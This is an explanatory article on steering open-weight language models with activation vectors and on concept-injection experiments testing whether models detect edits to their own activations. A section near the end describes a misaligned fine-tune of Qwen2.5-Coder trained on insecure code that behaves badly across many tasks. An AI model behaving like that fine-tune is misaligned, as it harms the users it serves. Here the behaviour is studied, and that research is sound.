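Hobbyists soon got the method in software they already used. llama.cpp is a free program for running open-weight models on ordinary computers, and repeng can export its vectors in llama.cpp's file format. llama.cpp added support for applying such vectors and then its own tool for making them, *cvector-generator*. According to its commit history, the tool dates from June 15, 2024, and a "mean vector" option followed ten days later, so users can choose between PCA and the plain average. The first example in its instructions uses a Llama 3 model rounded to 4 bits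 and no GPU. A later release, b8416, extended support to Qwen3.5 and the other models that still lacked it, according to the release notes.

The number of people using these tools is less clear. A hobbyist called trollkotze published *miqu-control-vectors*, a collection of vectors for the Miqu model, along with patches for both repeng and llama.cpp. Seven months later the collection had six likes. Another hobbyist, who writes fiction with steered models, built a web page with a slider for each vector but had to restart the llama.cpp server after every change. Steering reached hobbyist software within months, but the available evidence suggests that it had a few enthusiasts rather than many users.

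According to the library's documentation, training doesn't work on mixture-of-experts models such as Mixtral, which send each token through only some of their parameters. Many of the largest open-weight models now use that design.

### The Eiffel Tower Llama

Golden Gate Claude was the best-known example of steering. In *The Eiffel Tower Llama*, Louapre (2025) tried to build an equivalent on Llama 3.1 8B. Louapre works at Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models, and knew of nobody who had publicly reproduced the demonstration in the eighteen months since its release.

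Like Anthropic, Louapre got the vector from a feature of a sparse autoencoder rather than from paired prompts. Other researchers had already trained the autoencoder on Llama and published it. A search through its features turned up only one in layer 15 of 32 that clearly stood for the Eiffel Tower, and Louapre used the matching column of the autoencoder's decoder as the steering vector.

The hard part was choosing the steering strength, because the same model with the same vector needed different strengths for different questions. At a strength of 8, the model answered "Who are you?" by claiming to be a large metal structure, while at 11 it produced repetitive gibberish. But when Louapre asked for business ideas, 8 had no obvious effect, and at 11 the model mentioned the Eiffel Tower.

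Strengths transfer even less well between models. Anthropic had reported setting features to 5 to 10 times the highest value they reached on ordinary text. For the Eiffel Tower feature that value was 4.77, which gives strengths of roughly 25 to 50, but Llama almost always produced gibberish above 20. Louapre could not explain the gap. The effect of a given strength also varies by layer. In Llama 3.1 8B the length of the activation vector grows roughly in line with the layer number, so an added vector of length 8 is about as long as the activation at layer 8 and only a quarter as long at layer 32. The best setting at layer 15 was about half the length of the typical activation. This ratio is more useful than any absolute number to someone starting on another model, though it comes from one feature in one model.

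Louapre tested the steered model on 400 everyday requests. A second language model scored each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it brought in the Eiffel Tower, whether it followed the instruction and whether it was fluent. The scores for concept, instruction and fluency (c, i and f) then went into a harmonic mean:

3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

This score is zero if any of the three is zero, so an answer can't score well by repeating "Eiffel" and ignoring the question. For comparison, Louapre tested the unedited model with a system prompt telling it to refer to the Eiffel Tower in every answer. The prompted model scored 1.67 and the steered one 0.44.

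Steering often worked, but not reliably. The steered model averaged 1.03 for the concept, 1.35 for the instruction and 0.78 for fluency. The harmonic mean of those averages is about 1.0, but the actual score is less than half of that because so many individual answers scored zero on at least one of the three.

Two changes helped. One was clamping, which Anthropic had also used. Adding a vector raises the feature by the same amount whatever its current value. Clamping only makes up the difference to a fixed target:

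h′ = h + (c − f)d

In this formula, f is the feature's current value, c is the target and d is the feature's direction. Clamping brought the Eiffel Tower into more answers without hurting fluency. Louapre also made the sampling less random and penalised words the model had already used, which cut the repetition. Steering eight Eiffel Tower features at once, across four layers, worked little better than steering one, perhaps because they all had the same effect.

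About 20% of the test requests still got a zero on at least one score, and prompting worked better than steering. The steered model also sometimes said it was the Eiffel Tower and then took it back. Louapre suspects that other features counteract the edit but didn't test this. Anyone can try the steered model in Hugging Face's *eiffel-tower-llama-demo*, which runs on the company's shared GPUs.

So the basic effect reproduces on an open model. Nobody outside Anthropic can check whether its version worked better because Claude 3 Sonnet is larger, because the bridge feature was unusually good, or because of some unpublished setting.

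### Steering against prompting and fine-tuning

A single landmark is a narrow test of steering. *AxBench*, which Wu, Arora and colleagues presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2025, compared many methods across many concepts on Google's Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. Prompting came first and fine-tuning second, ahead of every method that edits activations. On the paper's 0-to-2 scoring, which Louapre had borrowed, prompting scored about 0.9 and steering with autoencoder features about 0.2.

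Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that the benchmark was unfair to autoencoders. A feature comes without a name, and the labels that *AxBench* relied on were the work of a language model. If the label is wrong, steering the feature can succeed and still score zero. The two researchers relabelled features using posts from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites where users tag their own posts. If a feature was active mostly on posts tagged "baseball", it got that label. They also chose a separate strength for each feature, where *AxBench* had used one for all of them, and tried values from 100 to 575. (Louapre's Llama broke above 20, although the two edits aren't quite the same.)

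For several of the Stack Exchange sites, features with the new labels came close to LoRA on Gemma 2 9B. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of extra weights. The features still scored below prompting. Prompting also did better than it had in *AxBench*, probably because "baseball" is an easier target than many of the old labels, so the new scores overstate how much steering improved. But steering had also nearly caught up with prompting on the score for the concept alone, and easier labels can't fully explain that. Most of the experiment ran within 24 hours per site on one machine with H100 cards, and parts ran on a single RTX 4090.

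The results also depend on how specific the target is. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested 72 concepts at three levels of detail in *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* A broad target might be enthusiasm, a narrower one a manner such as celebratory emphasis, and the narrowest a string of text such as the word "hooray". For each concept, they used 70 questions to build the vector, 5 to choose its strength and 30 to test it. A language model scored the answers from 0 to 4 on the same three criteria as before.

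On Gemma 2 9B, averaging the published harmonic means over personality, sentiment and style of language gives:

| Method | Broad aim | Manner | Exact wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 1.19 | 1.18 | 0.07 |
| Prompt | 2.96 | 3.21 | 3.12 |
| PCA vector | 1.78 | 1.49 | 0.07 |
| Average-difference vector | 3.00 | 2.85 | 0.09 |
| Trained vector (RePS) | 3.02 | 2.72 | 1.92 |

(The averages that Xu and colleagues give in their text are somewhat lower for the steering methods, but they show the same pattern.)

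A simple average of differences matched the prompt for broad aims, but for exact wording it did no better than leaving the model alone. This is roughly what one would expect from the arithmetic, since adding the same direction to every token can make a text more cheerful but is a poor way to make "hooray" appear once in the right place. RePS, which learns its vector by training on preferred and rejected answers, partly succeeded at exact wording on Gemma. Its scores were much lower on the other two models. For personality, for example, it scored 0.71 on Qwen 2.5 7B, compared with 2.12 on Gemma.

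PCA, the method Vogel chose, did much worse than the plain average. Xu and colleagues used a different software package, so their scores don't measure how well repeng itself performs. Still, the results suggest that someone making a vector for a broad trait should try the average first, since it takes no extra work. The study did not test fine-tuning, and it used a language model as the judge.

Some researchers have tried to close the gap between steering and prompting by making steering imitate prompting. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) measures how a prompt changes the activations and trains a simpler edit to reproduce that change. The best versions compared well with strong steering methods, but the paper's premise is that steering still struggles to beat prompting.

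Prompting has an advantage in all these comparisons because developers train chat models to follow instructions, but not to work with edited activations. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering a feature as "controlled damage" to the model and don't recommend it for products. Someone who only wants a cheerful chatbot is better off adding a sentence to the prompt.

The case for steering is stronger in research. If adding a direction to a model's activations makes it talk about baseball, that is causal evidence about the direction, which a correlation with baseball posts can't provide. Steering can also put a concept into the activations without putting it in the text. Concept injection relies on this to test whether a model can detect the edit.

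## An introspection experiment on a 32-billion-parameter model

In October 2025 Anthropic published a paper testing whether its Claude models can report on their own activations, and it released a second version in January 2026. Asking a model what it is thinking can't settle the question, because models learn from text in which people describe their thoughts and can imitate those descriptions. In concept injection, researchers add a known concept to the model's activations so they can check its answer against that concept. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) found that at the best settings Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 reported the injection and named the concept in about 20% of trials.

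In December 2025 Theia Vogel, the author of repeng, ran a similar test on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open-weight model that Alibaba built for programming. The model answered that it detected nothing. But its probability of answering "yes" rose slightly when Vogel had injected something, and with a longer prompt it rose above 50%.

### The laboratory result

Lindsey made vectors for 50 words, including "dust", "poetry" and "bread". For each word, Lindsey gave the model a request such as "Tell me about bread", recorded the activations just before the reply, and subtracted the average activations for 100 other words. In the test, Lindsey told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its activations and would do so in half the trials. Lindsey then asked whether the model detected an injected thought and, if so, what it was about. The injection began just before this question and continued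 while the model wrote its answer.

Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, graded the answers. An answer counted as a success only if it was coherent, said yes, named the right concept, and reported the injection before mentioning the concept. The order matters because steering makes a model talk about the concept whether or not it notices the injection. Anthropic's *Signs of introspection in large language models* (2025) reports that Golden Gate Claude seemed to recognise its obsession only after it had mentioned the bridge repeatedly. Any reader of the conversation could have inferred the obsession from those mentions.

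The 20% figure applies to one layer, about two-thirds of the way through the model, and to the best injection strengths. Weaker injections usually had no effect on the answer, and stronger ones produced hallucinations or garbled text. In one failed trial with the "ocean" vector, the model denied detecting anything and then wrote that the ocean was calm.

Several checks support the result. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the Claude models that Anthropic had released to the public claimed to detect one. Injecting the same vectors while asking unrelated questions, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment, did not make Claude answer yes more often. Lindsey also tested whether Claude said yes only because that let it talk about the concept. In a variant of the prompt, Claude could talk about any concept if it detected nothing, and it still succeeded in 18% of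 50 trials.

Random vectors also had an effect, but a weaker one. They had to be as long as a concept vector at strength 8, four times the usual setting, and Claude then reported an injection in only 9 of 100 trials. One mechanism Lindsey proposes is an anomaly detector that would respond when activations differ from what the context would normally produce.

Lindsey counts a model's report as introspective awareness only if it meets four conditions. The report must be accurate. It must depend causally on the state it describes. The state must influence the report inside the model, not through text the model has already written. Finally, the report must come from a representation of the state itself, such as "a thought about bread"; an impulse to say "bread" is not enough. Lindsey has only indirect evidence for the fourth condition.

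### Inject, remove, then ask

Vogel was between jobs at the time. The web version on vgel.me describes the work as part of a "Funemployment Arc", and the PDF gives the author's affiliation as "Independent". Prime Intellect, which rents out GPUs, paid for the computing. Vogel has since joined the research group Alignment of Complex Systems.

Vogel (2025), in *Small Models Can Introspect, Too*, used repeng to make a vector for "cat" and another for "bread" by contrasting requests to talk about the concept with requests to talk about anything. With either vector active at a strength of 20, Qwen wrote fluent sentences about cats or bread when asked what it was thinking about.

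The experiment has five steps:

1. Add the vector to layers 21 to 42 of the model's 64, at a strength of 20.
2. Run the first part of the conversation through the model. It consists of a user message explaining the experiment and a ready-made reply that contains only a pair of brackets. The software stores the keys and values for all of it in the KV cache.
3. Remove the vector.
4. Add a second user message, which asks whether the model detects an injected thought in its previous message, and the first words of the reply, "The answer is".
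5. Read the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the next word.

The code also runs the same conversation without the vector, for comparison.

The order of the steps limits how the vector can affect the answer. In Anthropic's experiment, the injection was still active while Claude answered, so it could directly affect the choice of each word. In Vogel's experiment, the model answered without the injection active, so the vector could affect the answer only through the cache.

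The first reply is ready-made, so its text is identical with and without the injection. If the model had written that reply while the vector was active, it might have mentioned cats and then answered the question by reading its own text. Using the same text meets Lindsey's condition that the influence stay inside the model. It doesn't show what kind of influence the injection has, since altered keys and values could also just disturb the answer.

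### A shift too small to sample

After the "cat" injection, Qwen answered that there had been no injected thought. Yet the probability of "yes" had risen from 0.150% to 0.522%.

Sampling would almost certainly miss this difference. Out of a thousand answers, about five would be "yes" with the injection and one or two without it. To tell the two rates apart reliably, a researcher would need nearly 4,000 answers in each condition (for a test at the 5% level with 80% power). The logits give both probabilities after one pass through the model per condition.

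Vogel imagines the model as a collection of circuits that share the same weights. Some, formed by sceptical text or by chat training, push towards "no" whatever happens, while others push towards "yes" only when there was an injection. A better prompt might strengthen the second kind.

Vogel therefore gave the model two pieces of background in the first message, the abstract of Lindsey's paper and a summary of a post on X by Janus, a pseudonymous writer on language models. Janus argues that transformers can in principle introspect, because information from earlier tokens can reach the answer by a great many routes. Information that moves up m layers and across n tokens, one step at a time and in any order, can take C(m+n, n) routes. That is 10 routes for two layers and three tokens, and an astronomical number for a real model and a long text. However, a model may not have learned to use these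 routes.

The background information made a large difference, so Vogel tried two variations on it with the "cat" vector. One replaced it with the same number of tokens of lorem ipsum, a meaningless Latin filler text. The other kept it but misstated where the injection was. The table's last column is calculated from Vogel's percentages. The odds of "yes" are its probability divided by the probability of any other answer.

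| Concept | Text in the first message | "Yes" without injection | "Yes" with injection | Odds multiplied by about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | explanation only | 0.150% | 0.522% | 3.5 |
| bread | explanation only | 0.150% | 0.193% | 1.3 |
| cat | with background information | 0.757% | 53.1% | 150 |
| bread | with background information | 0.757% | 20.2% | 33 |
| cat | with background information, false location | 3.3% | 22.3% | 8 |
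| cat | with filler text | 0.020% | 4.2% | 220 |

The figure for "bread" without background information is too small to be strong evidence. In a later run, the unedited model gave "yes" 0.170% instead of 0.150%, and that difference is about half of the supposed effect.

Vogel concludes from the filler text that length doesn't fully explain the improvement, since "yes" reached only 4.2% with filler and 53.1% with real information. But the injection multiplied the odds of "yes" by at least as much with the filler as with the information, which suggests otherwise. The information clearly raised the starting probability of "yes" from 0.020% to 0.757%, so a shift in the odds of about the same size was enough to make "yes" the more likely answer.

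The background information may have made the model more likely to say yes without making it better at detecting the injection. The length of the message could account for the rest, because Vogel steers every token of the first message and a longer message leaves more altered keys and values in the cache.

The result with the false location is harder to explain this way. Vogel introduced the error by accident while debugging the code. According to the prompt, the concept was between the brackets in the ready-made reply, but the vector covered both messages. Only one sentence differed from the accurate prompt, and the vector was the same, but the injection multiplied the odds by 8 instead of 150. If the vector only added noise that made any answer less certain, that sentence shouldn't matter so much.

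One possible reason is that the false statement directed the model's attention to the brackets, where very few tokens were steered. Another is that the answer is sensitive to small wording changes in general. Vogel tried only one version of each sentence, which isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

### Saying yes without saying what

Vogel's 53% for "cat" is the probability of a single word, for one concept and one prompt. Lindsey's 20% is the share of written answers that succeeded across many words, and an answer had to name the concept to count as a success. The higher figure therefore doesn't mean that Qwen did better than Claude.

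Qwen could hardly name the concept. Its ordinary answers gave nothing useful, so Vogel wrote the beginning of the reply, "The answer is yes, and the injected thought seems to be", and used the logit lens to look for "cat" at each layer. The probability of "cat" never rose much above 0.5%. The words whose probability rose most were ones like "inject", "concept" and "thought" and, when the prompt included the background information, the first part of "Anthropic". Vogel suspects that the model had trouble separating the injected concept from the text it was injected into, which was also about injecting concepts. Under Lindsey's rules, all such answers would have counted as failures.

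Two concepts are also too few to estimate how often Qwen detects an injection. The results for "cat" and "bread" differed widely, and Lindsey found that Claude missed some words at strengths where it detected others. The experiment tested only one model, which is too few to support the plural in Vogel's title. Qwen2.5-Coder is a specialised model, and a general chat model of the same size might respond quite differently. The experiment does show that a 32-billion-parameter model can have an internal response to an injection when its written answers show none.

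### Questions with only one right answer

Steering might make Qwen more likely to answer "yes" to any question. To check this, Vogel took the 20 control questions from Lindsey's paper and dropped four for which unedited Qwen already gave "yes" a probability above 1%. Vogel asked the other 16 after the same long first message, with the vector active on that message as before.

The average probability of "yes" rose from 0.001% to 0.005% with the "cat" vector and to 0.003% with the "bread" vector. If the "cat" vector had multiplied the odds of "yes" by 150 for every question, the average with that vector would have been about 0.15%. A uniform increase in the odds of "yes" therefore can't explain the result.

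But the control questions were much easier than the question about injected thoughts. Qwen was almost certain that humans can't breathe underwater, and a disturbance that makes a model less certain has little effect on that answer. It would have more effect on questions where the model was less certain to begin with, but Vogel dropped the most uncertain ones, such as whether snakes have eyelids.

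### Where the "yes" appears

Vogel also applied the logit lens to the later layers and added up the probabilities of five versions of "yes" at each layer, including capitalized and lowercase forms and one in Chinese. The injection was applied to the first part of the conversation and ended at layer 42, but "yes" did not begin to appear in the answer until about layer 46.

The probability of "yes" then rose and fell twice. It rose from layer 46 to 52 only with the long prompt and a strong injection. It rose again from layer 52 to about 60 in every condition and, more weakly, in the unedited model. In the last two layers, it dropped sharply every time.

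Vogel tentatively suggests that an early circuit responds to fewer injections but is more accurate, while a later one responds more easily and also gives false alarms. The final drop might mean that training taught the model to hold back accurate reports. But the second rise and the low final figure also occurred without an injection, so the last layers must lower "yes" even when "no" is correct, as one would expect if they favour "no" in general. Vogel warns that the logit lens can mislead and that the pattern is hard to interpret clearly.

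The choice of layers for the injection mattered a great deal. Vogel first picked layers 21 to 42 because they are roughly the middle third of the model. He later tried every range of consecutive layers to find the highest probability of "yes" with the "cat" vector. Layers 18 to 33 came close to the best. With background information, injecting there gave a probability of "yes" of 89.5% for "cat" and 73.0% for "bread".

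The figure for "cat" is probably too high, because Vogel used it to choose the range. Vogel didn't use "bread" for that choice, so its rise from 20.2% is better evidence. The average answer to the control questions didn't change.

Oddly, with the vector on layers 18 to 33, Qwen no longer talked about cats or bread when asked what it was thinking about, and offered to help the user instead. The setting that made the injection easiest to detect was therefore a poor one for making the model talk about the concept. This counts against the idea that "yes" is only a by-product of a tendency to mention cats, but the model may have been responding to a disturbance in its activations rather than to the concept of a cat. Vogel had no firm explanation and planned to investigate further.

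### A cache from a misaligned model

In his last experiment, Vogel replaced the everyday concepts with a whole change of character. Earlier in 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues had described emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow task makes it behave badly across many others. They had fine-tuned models to write insecure code, and the ones they published included a version of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B.

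Vogel used this fine-tune in two ways. The first was to make a vector from it. Vogel ran the original and the fine-tune on the same list of harmful requests and took the difference between their activations, so the contrast was between two models instead of two prompts. (Subtracting this vector ought to have produced an exceptionally well-behaved model. It produced one that repeated "Certainly" dozens of times.)

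In the second way, which needed no vector, the fine-tune processed the first part of the conversation and filled the KV cache, and the original Qwen then answered the question from that cache. The original can use the fine-tune's cache because the two models have the same layers and dimensions. Together the models take up 128 GB at 16 bits, which is too much for one 80 GB card, so the software had to move the cache between devices partway through.

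With the background information, "yes" rose from 0.757% to 5.3% with the vector and 6.0% with the fine-tune's cache. The vector worked better at a strength of 10 than at 20, for reasons Vogel could not identify. Vogel could not get the model to describe the change in either case.

The cache swap adds nothing artificial to the activations. Every key and value came from a working model reading ordinary text, so the result is harder to dismiss as the effect of a crude edit. The control questions are less reassuring here, though. With the fine-tune's cache, their average probability of "yes" rose about 16 times, from 0.001% to 0.016%, while the odds of "yes" on the question about injected thoughts rose only about 8 times. The spread between the 16 control questions suggests that one or two of them caused most of their rise, but on these figures a general drift towards "yes" could account for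 the result.

### Reviewers, code and cost

Vogel names Antra Tessera, Max Loeffler, Grace Kind and someone who goes by xlr8harder as informal reviewers of the work. Tessera also suggested searching for a better range of layers, which led to the highest numbers in the study.

Vogel published the code, every prompt in full and the list of control questions. Anyone with an 80 GB GPU can rerun the "cat" and "bread" experiments or try other words, and recalculating the odds requires only the published percentages. Lindsey also published the prompts and word lists, but the models are available only through Anthropic.

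The experiments needed very little computing. Each row of the table takes two passes over a few hundred tokens. The largest job was the search over layers, which had 2,016 possible ranges. At a generous two seconds each for a prompt of that length, the search would take a little over an hour on one card and cost about $2 at the rate used earlier. The actual cost would also include loading the models, debugging and failed attempts. Vogel thanks Prime Intellect for compute funding but doesn't give an amount.

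On December 21, 2025, a summary of *Small Models Can Introspect, Too* appeared on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, where commenters raised the first objections.

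## How the introspection result was tested, disputed and extended

Victor Godet, one of those commenters, was new to interpretability research and had just tried Anthropic's experiment on small open-weight models. Godet objected that steering adds noise to a model's activations, and that noise alone can turn a "no" into a "yes". Vogel disagreed. Over the following months, academics, hobbyists and a team that included Lindsey ran further tests. They used open-weight models, so when their results conflicted they could try each other's set-ups and read each other's code.

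### Can noise produce a "yes"?

In *Introspection or confusion?*, Godet (2025) worked mainly with a 22-billion-parameter Mistral model, the largest that ran comfortably on Godet's own hardware. The steering vector was the difference between the model's activations for "Hi! How are you?" and for the same words in capitals. Godet added it at the last token of a prompt asking whether the model detected an injected thought, and measured the "Yes" logit minus the "No" logit. Godet then repeated the test with the question "Do you believe that 1+1=3?"

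The difference rose for both questions, in much the same pattern across layers and strengths. At a strength of about 6, the model answered "yes" to the first question and "no" to the second, which looks like introspection, but Godet offers a simpler explanation. When a model strongly favours "no", the difference is very negative, while the average over all sorts of activations is near zero. An edit that scrambles the activations therefore tends to pull the difference up towards zero, whatever the question, and the answer switches to "yes" sooner for some questions than for others.

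An invented example shows why a few control questions can mislead. Suppose the logit difference between "yes" and "no" starts at −4 for the question about injected thoughts and at −10 for the control question about a sum, and that noise halves both. The probability of "yes" rises from 1.8% to 12% on the first question and from 0.005% to 0.7% on the second. The second shift is larger in logits (5, against 2) but looks much smaller in percentage points. Godet complained that Anthropic had reported testing control questions without publishing the data needed to tell whether this had happened.

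In the comments on Vogel's post, Godet added that the choice of layers looked like cherry-picking. Vogel answered that layers 21 to 42 were the first ones tried. The effect of a given strength, such as the 20 Vogel used, varies between models. Another project had needed strengths of 0.7 on Llama 3.1 8B and 525 on Gemma 3 4B to get similar behaviour. Vogel had also tried the "bread" vector at 500. Qwen then answered yes about half the time even without background information, but it also answered yes to half of the control questions, whereas at 20 its answers to those questions had hardly changed.

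Vogel's numbers support this reply even in logits. With the background information, the "cat" vector raised the question about injected thoughts by about 5.0 logits and the controls by about 1.6. The controls had started much further from zero, so a pull towards zero in proportion to the distance should have moved them more. (The control figures are averages of tiny, rounded probabilities, so 1.6 is only approximate.)

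Vogel made three other points. Godet's models answered while the vector was still active, whereas Qwen answered from the cache after Vogel had removed it. Misstating the injection's location had weakened the effect, which noise wouldn't explain. And the cache from the misaligned fine-tune had produced a similar shift without an artificial vector, but this last argument failed in later testing.

### Asking where instead of whether

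The exchange persuaded Godet that something like introspection might be happening, but Godet still thought the set-up made it hard to distinguish from noise. Godet had earlier suggested asking the model where the injection was, and now ran that experiment.

The prompt contains five numbered sentences, drawn at random from a list of 100. Godet injects a concept vector into every token of one sentence, and the model completes a reply that identifies the sentence with the injected thought. Each prediction takes one pass through the model. Godet injects the same vector into each of the five sentences in turn, so a model that always answers "3" is right exactly one time in five. A model reduced to guessing by the noise also scores about 20%, and a tendency to say yes doesn't raise the score.

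Models began to exceed 20% accuracy at around one billion parameters, and accuracy generally rose with size. Gemma 3 27B reached 98% with the injection at layer 18 of 62, but that was the best layer in a sweep with only 50 predictions per layer. Godet concluded that even very small models can introspect.

The test accounts for noise, but a model could pass it by choosing whichever sentence stands out. One commenter ran it on Qwen 2.5 14B with different questions. The model picked the steered sentence 89% of the time when asked about an injected thought, 90% when asked which sentence was most abstract, and 1% when asked which was most concrete. Godet made the vectors from pairs such as "dog" and "animal", so abstractness may be part of what they add.

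Another commenter altered the text of one sentence rather than the model's activations. When asked which sentence contained an injected thought, the same Qwen model chose the altered one 100% of the time if it had typos, 92% if it was in capitals and 87% if it was in French. When one sentence was steered and another was full of typos, the model chose the one with typos 94% of the time. Warning it that one sentence might be an odd-looking decoy reduced that only slightly, to 92.5%.

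So the injection leaves a trace that the model can locate and use, which Godet's original objection would not have predicted. But the model doesn't seem to distinguish an edited activation from a badly typed sentence.

### From a blog post to a paper

Vogel, now publishing as Theia Pearson-Vogel, turned the December experiment into a paper, *Latent Introspection*, with three co-authors from the Alignment of Complex Systems group at Charles University in Prague. The Czech Science Foundation funded the work, and Prime Intellect again donated computing time, towards a total of about 600 GPU-hours. The four researchers posted a first version in February 2026 and submitted it to ICML. The conference's 2026 site lists the paper but doesn't specify whether it is in the main programme or a workshop.

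The third version, *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026), kept the same model and order of steps but used nine concepts instead of two (cats, bread, love, fear, death, truth, creativity, programming and music) and ran everything with ten random seeds. It also combined four descriptions of the intervention with six background options, giving 24 prompts. One description is accurate, one falsely says the researchers have fine-tuned the weights, one only says a concept may seem "salient", and one speaks poetically of echoes. The background can be nothing, Vogel's earlier text on introspection in language models, filler, a poetic text, a cheerful text about balcony gardening, or a history of introspection in human psychology.

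The probabilities of "yes" with the accurate description, averaged over the nine concepts, show how much the background text matters. The figures for the filler and the poetic text come from vgel, Vaněk and colleagues' forum summary of the first version, *Latent Introspection (and other open-source introspection papers)*.

| Background text | "Yes" without injection | "Yes" with injection |
|---|---|---|
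| none | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| introspection in language models | 0.8% | 39.9% |
| filler of the same length | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| poetic text on attention | 46.9% | 30.2% |

This removes one doubt about the December result. In that test, filler multiplied the odds of "yes" by at least as much as the real information did. Here, the chance of "yes" without the injection is 0.8% with either text. The injection multiplies the odds by about 80 with the information and about 6 with the filler, so length alone can't explain the gain.

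The last row shows how erratic the effect is. With the poetic text, Qwen answers yes nearly half the time without an injection, and less often with one. The team scores each prompt by averaging the probability of "yes" after an injection and the probability of "no" without one, so guessing scores 50%. With the accurate description, the score ranges from 42% to 70% depending on the background. Asking whether some concept "seems particularly salient" scores higher, at 68% to 84%. But Pearson-Vogel and colleagues acknowledge that a model could answer that question simply because the concept is active, without detecting any intervention.

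### The answer to the noise objection

To test Godet's objection, the team took 16 of the 24 prompts and replaced each concept vector with a random vector of the same length at every layer. The random vectors raised "yes" by 0.24 percentage points on average, and the concept vectors raised it by 21.1.

The exception was the prompt with the "salient" description and the poetic text, where random vectors raised "yes" by 10.9 points and concept vectors raised it by 45.1. That prompt alone adds about 0.7 points to the random-vector average, so random vectors must have shifted answers to the other 15 slightly towards "no" on average.

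The comparison shows that an edit of the right size isn't enough to produce the effect, but I don't think it fully answers Godet. Two edits of equal length can disturb the computation by very different amounts, because a random direction among 5,120 dimensions mostly misses the directions that later layers respond to, while a concept vector doesn't.

The control questions are harder than in December. The four that Vogel had dropped are back as a separate group of "confusing" questions, and the set also includes eight questions whose answer is plainly yes and six with no clear answer, such as whether a calzone is a pizza. With the accurate description, answers to the plain questions moved by less than 0.2 points. Answers to the confusing ones moved by up to 25.8 points, and with several background texts they moved more than answers to the question about injected thoughts. The injected-thought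 question clearly had the largest shift, at 39.1 points, only with the text on introspection in language models. Godet was therefore right that steering easily moves uncertain answers, which probably explains part of the effect.

### Which concept was it?

Noise could make a model say yes, but it wouldn't help the model identify which concept a researcher had chosen. Qwen still couldn't name the concept unaided, so the team gave it a numbered list of the nine concepts plus "no injection", shuffled the order every time, and measured the probability it gave each digit. The vector is no longer active at that point, and the right digit changes with each shuffle, so a tendency to say "love" doesn't by itself produce the digit next to "love".

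The team measured the result as mutual information, which is how much the uncertainty about the model's guess shrinks once one knows the injected concept:

I = H(guess) − H(guess | concept)

H is the uncertainty in bits. I is zero if the guesses are unrelated to the injection, and log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits, if they are always right for all nine concepts. With the accurate description, Qwen reached 0.61 bits without background text and 1.05 with the text on introspection in language models. The best of the 24 prompts, which combined the poetic description with the history of human introspection, reached 1.66. The remaining uncertainty is about the same as in a choice among three equally likely concepts instead of nine.

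The figures come from applying the logit lens at layer 62 of 64, where the signal is near its peak. The signal drops sharply in the last two layers, so Qwen's actual answers contain less information than layer 62 does.

The average also hides large differences between concepts. For the prompt that scored 1.05 bits:

| Concept | Chosen when injected | Chosen on average, whatever was injected |
|---|---|---|
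| programming | 99.7% | 43.0% |
| truth | 95.6% | 32.1% |
| love | 38.9% | 4.8% |
| music | 11.8% | 6.3% |
| fear | 10.2% | 1.6% |
| death | 5.9% | 10.7% |
| creativity | 4.2% | 1.2% |
| cats | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| bread | 0.2% | 0.2% |

Qwen chose the right concept about 30% of the time, compared with the 11% expected from guessing. Three quarters of its choices were "programming" or "truth", the first perhaps because Qwen is a coding model. When the team injected "cats" or "bread", the two concepts used throughout the December experiment, Qwen mostly chose "programming" or "truth" instead.

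The sample of nine concepts is also small, and vgel and colleagues say they chose them partly because the model detected them well, so detection rates for ordinary words would probably be lower.

### Results that did not hold up

The misalignment experiment's result held up least well. In December, Vogel had interpreted the effects of the misaligned fine-tune's vector and cache as detection. Over the full set of prompts, the vector raised "yes" by 2.0 points on the question about injected thoughts and by 16.6 on the control questions with no clear answer. The cache raised it by 0.8 and 11.9 points, respectively. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues no longer interpret these shifts as detection. The result for one prompt is still unexplained. With the poetic description and no background text, the vector raised "yes" by 32.9 points on the question about injected thoughts and by only 0.7 on the controls.

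The advantage of telling the model about introspection did not carry over to Llama 3.3 70B either. Without any background text, Llama scored 75.2%, far better than the smaller Qwen. With the text on introspection, it fell to 37.9% because it said yes 97% of the time when there had been no injection. That score implies that it said yes about 73% of the time after a real injection, so the injection made "yes" less likely.

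Qwen2.5 72B behaved differently again, scoring 55% with the accurate description and no background, and 79% to 94% with any background text. Its best score, 96.6%, came from the false story about fine-tuning combined with the poetic text, so the texts don't work by giving the model correct information about its situation.

With prompts that got more "yes" answers after an injection, Qwen 32B also tended to identify the concept better (a correlation of 0.68), which suggested that both draw on one ability. The correlation was 0.23 in Llama and 0.19 in the larger Qwen, and neither was statistically significant. The team ran only three seeds on each of these models.

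### What happens if the vector stays on

Another independent test, by Agastya Sridharan, reached a much more sceptical conclusion. Sridharan (2026), in *Introspection or entropy?*, tested 14 open-weight models from five families with 50 concepts, seven layers and five strengths. The design drew on the work of Hahami and colleagues. It compares how far an injection moves the YES-minus-NO logit difference on the detection question with how far it moves it on a factual question such as "Is the Earth flat?":

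score = shift on detection − shift on fact

The average score was 0.013, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.14 to 0.16. Individual models' scores ranged from 4.14 for a Qwen with 1.7 billion parameters to −2.83 for one with 32 billion. Across questions, the starting difference best predicted the shift. Strong answers in either direction moved towards zero, as Godet had proposed, including some obvious "yes" answers, which moved towards "no".

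Sridharan then asked about one concept while injecting another, for example asking about oceans while injecting "masquerades". A model that recognises the injected concept should say yes more often when the two match. None of the 14 models did so to a statistically significant degree. In Sridharan's explanation of Anthropic's result, the disturbance first leads the model to say yes, and the still-active vector then makes it name the injected concept.

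Vogel read Sridharan's code and found that it kept steering the model while it answered. Vogel thinks this adds the noise Sridharan measured and makes it impossible to tell whether the model recognized the injection or was steered into its choice of words. Sridharan's results are therefore good evidence about experiments that steer during the answer, including Anthropic's, but they don't directly apply to experiments where the injection ends before the question is asked.

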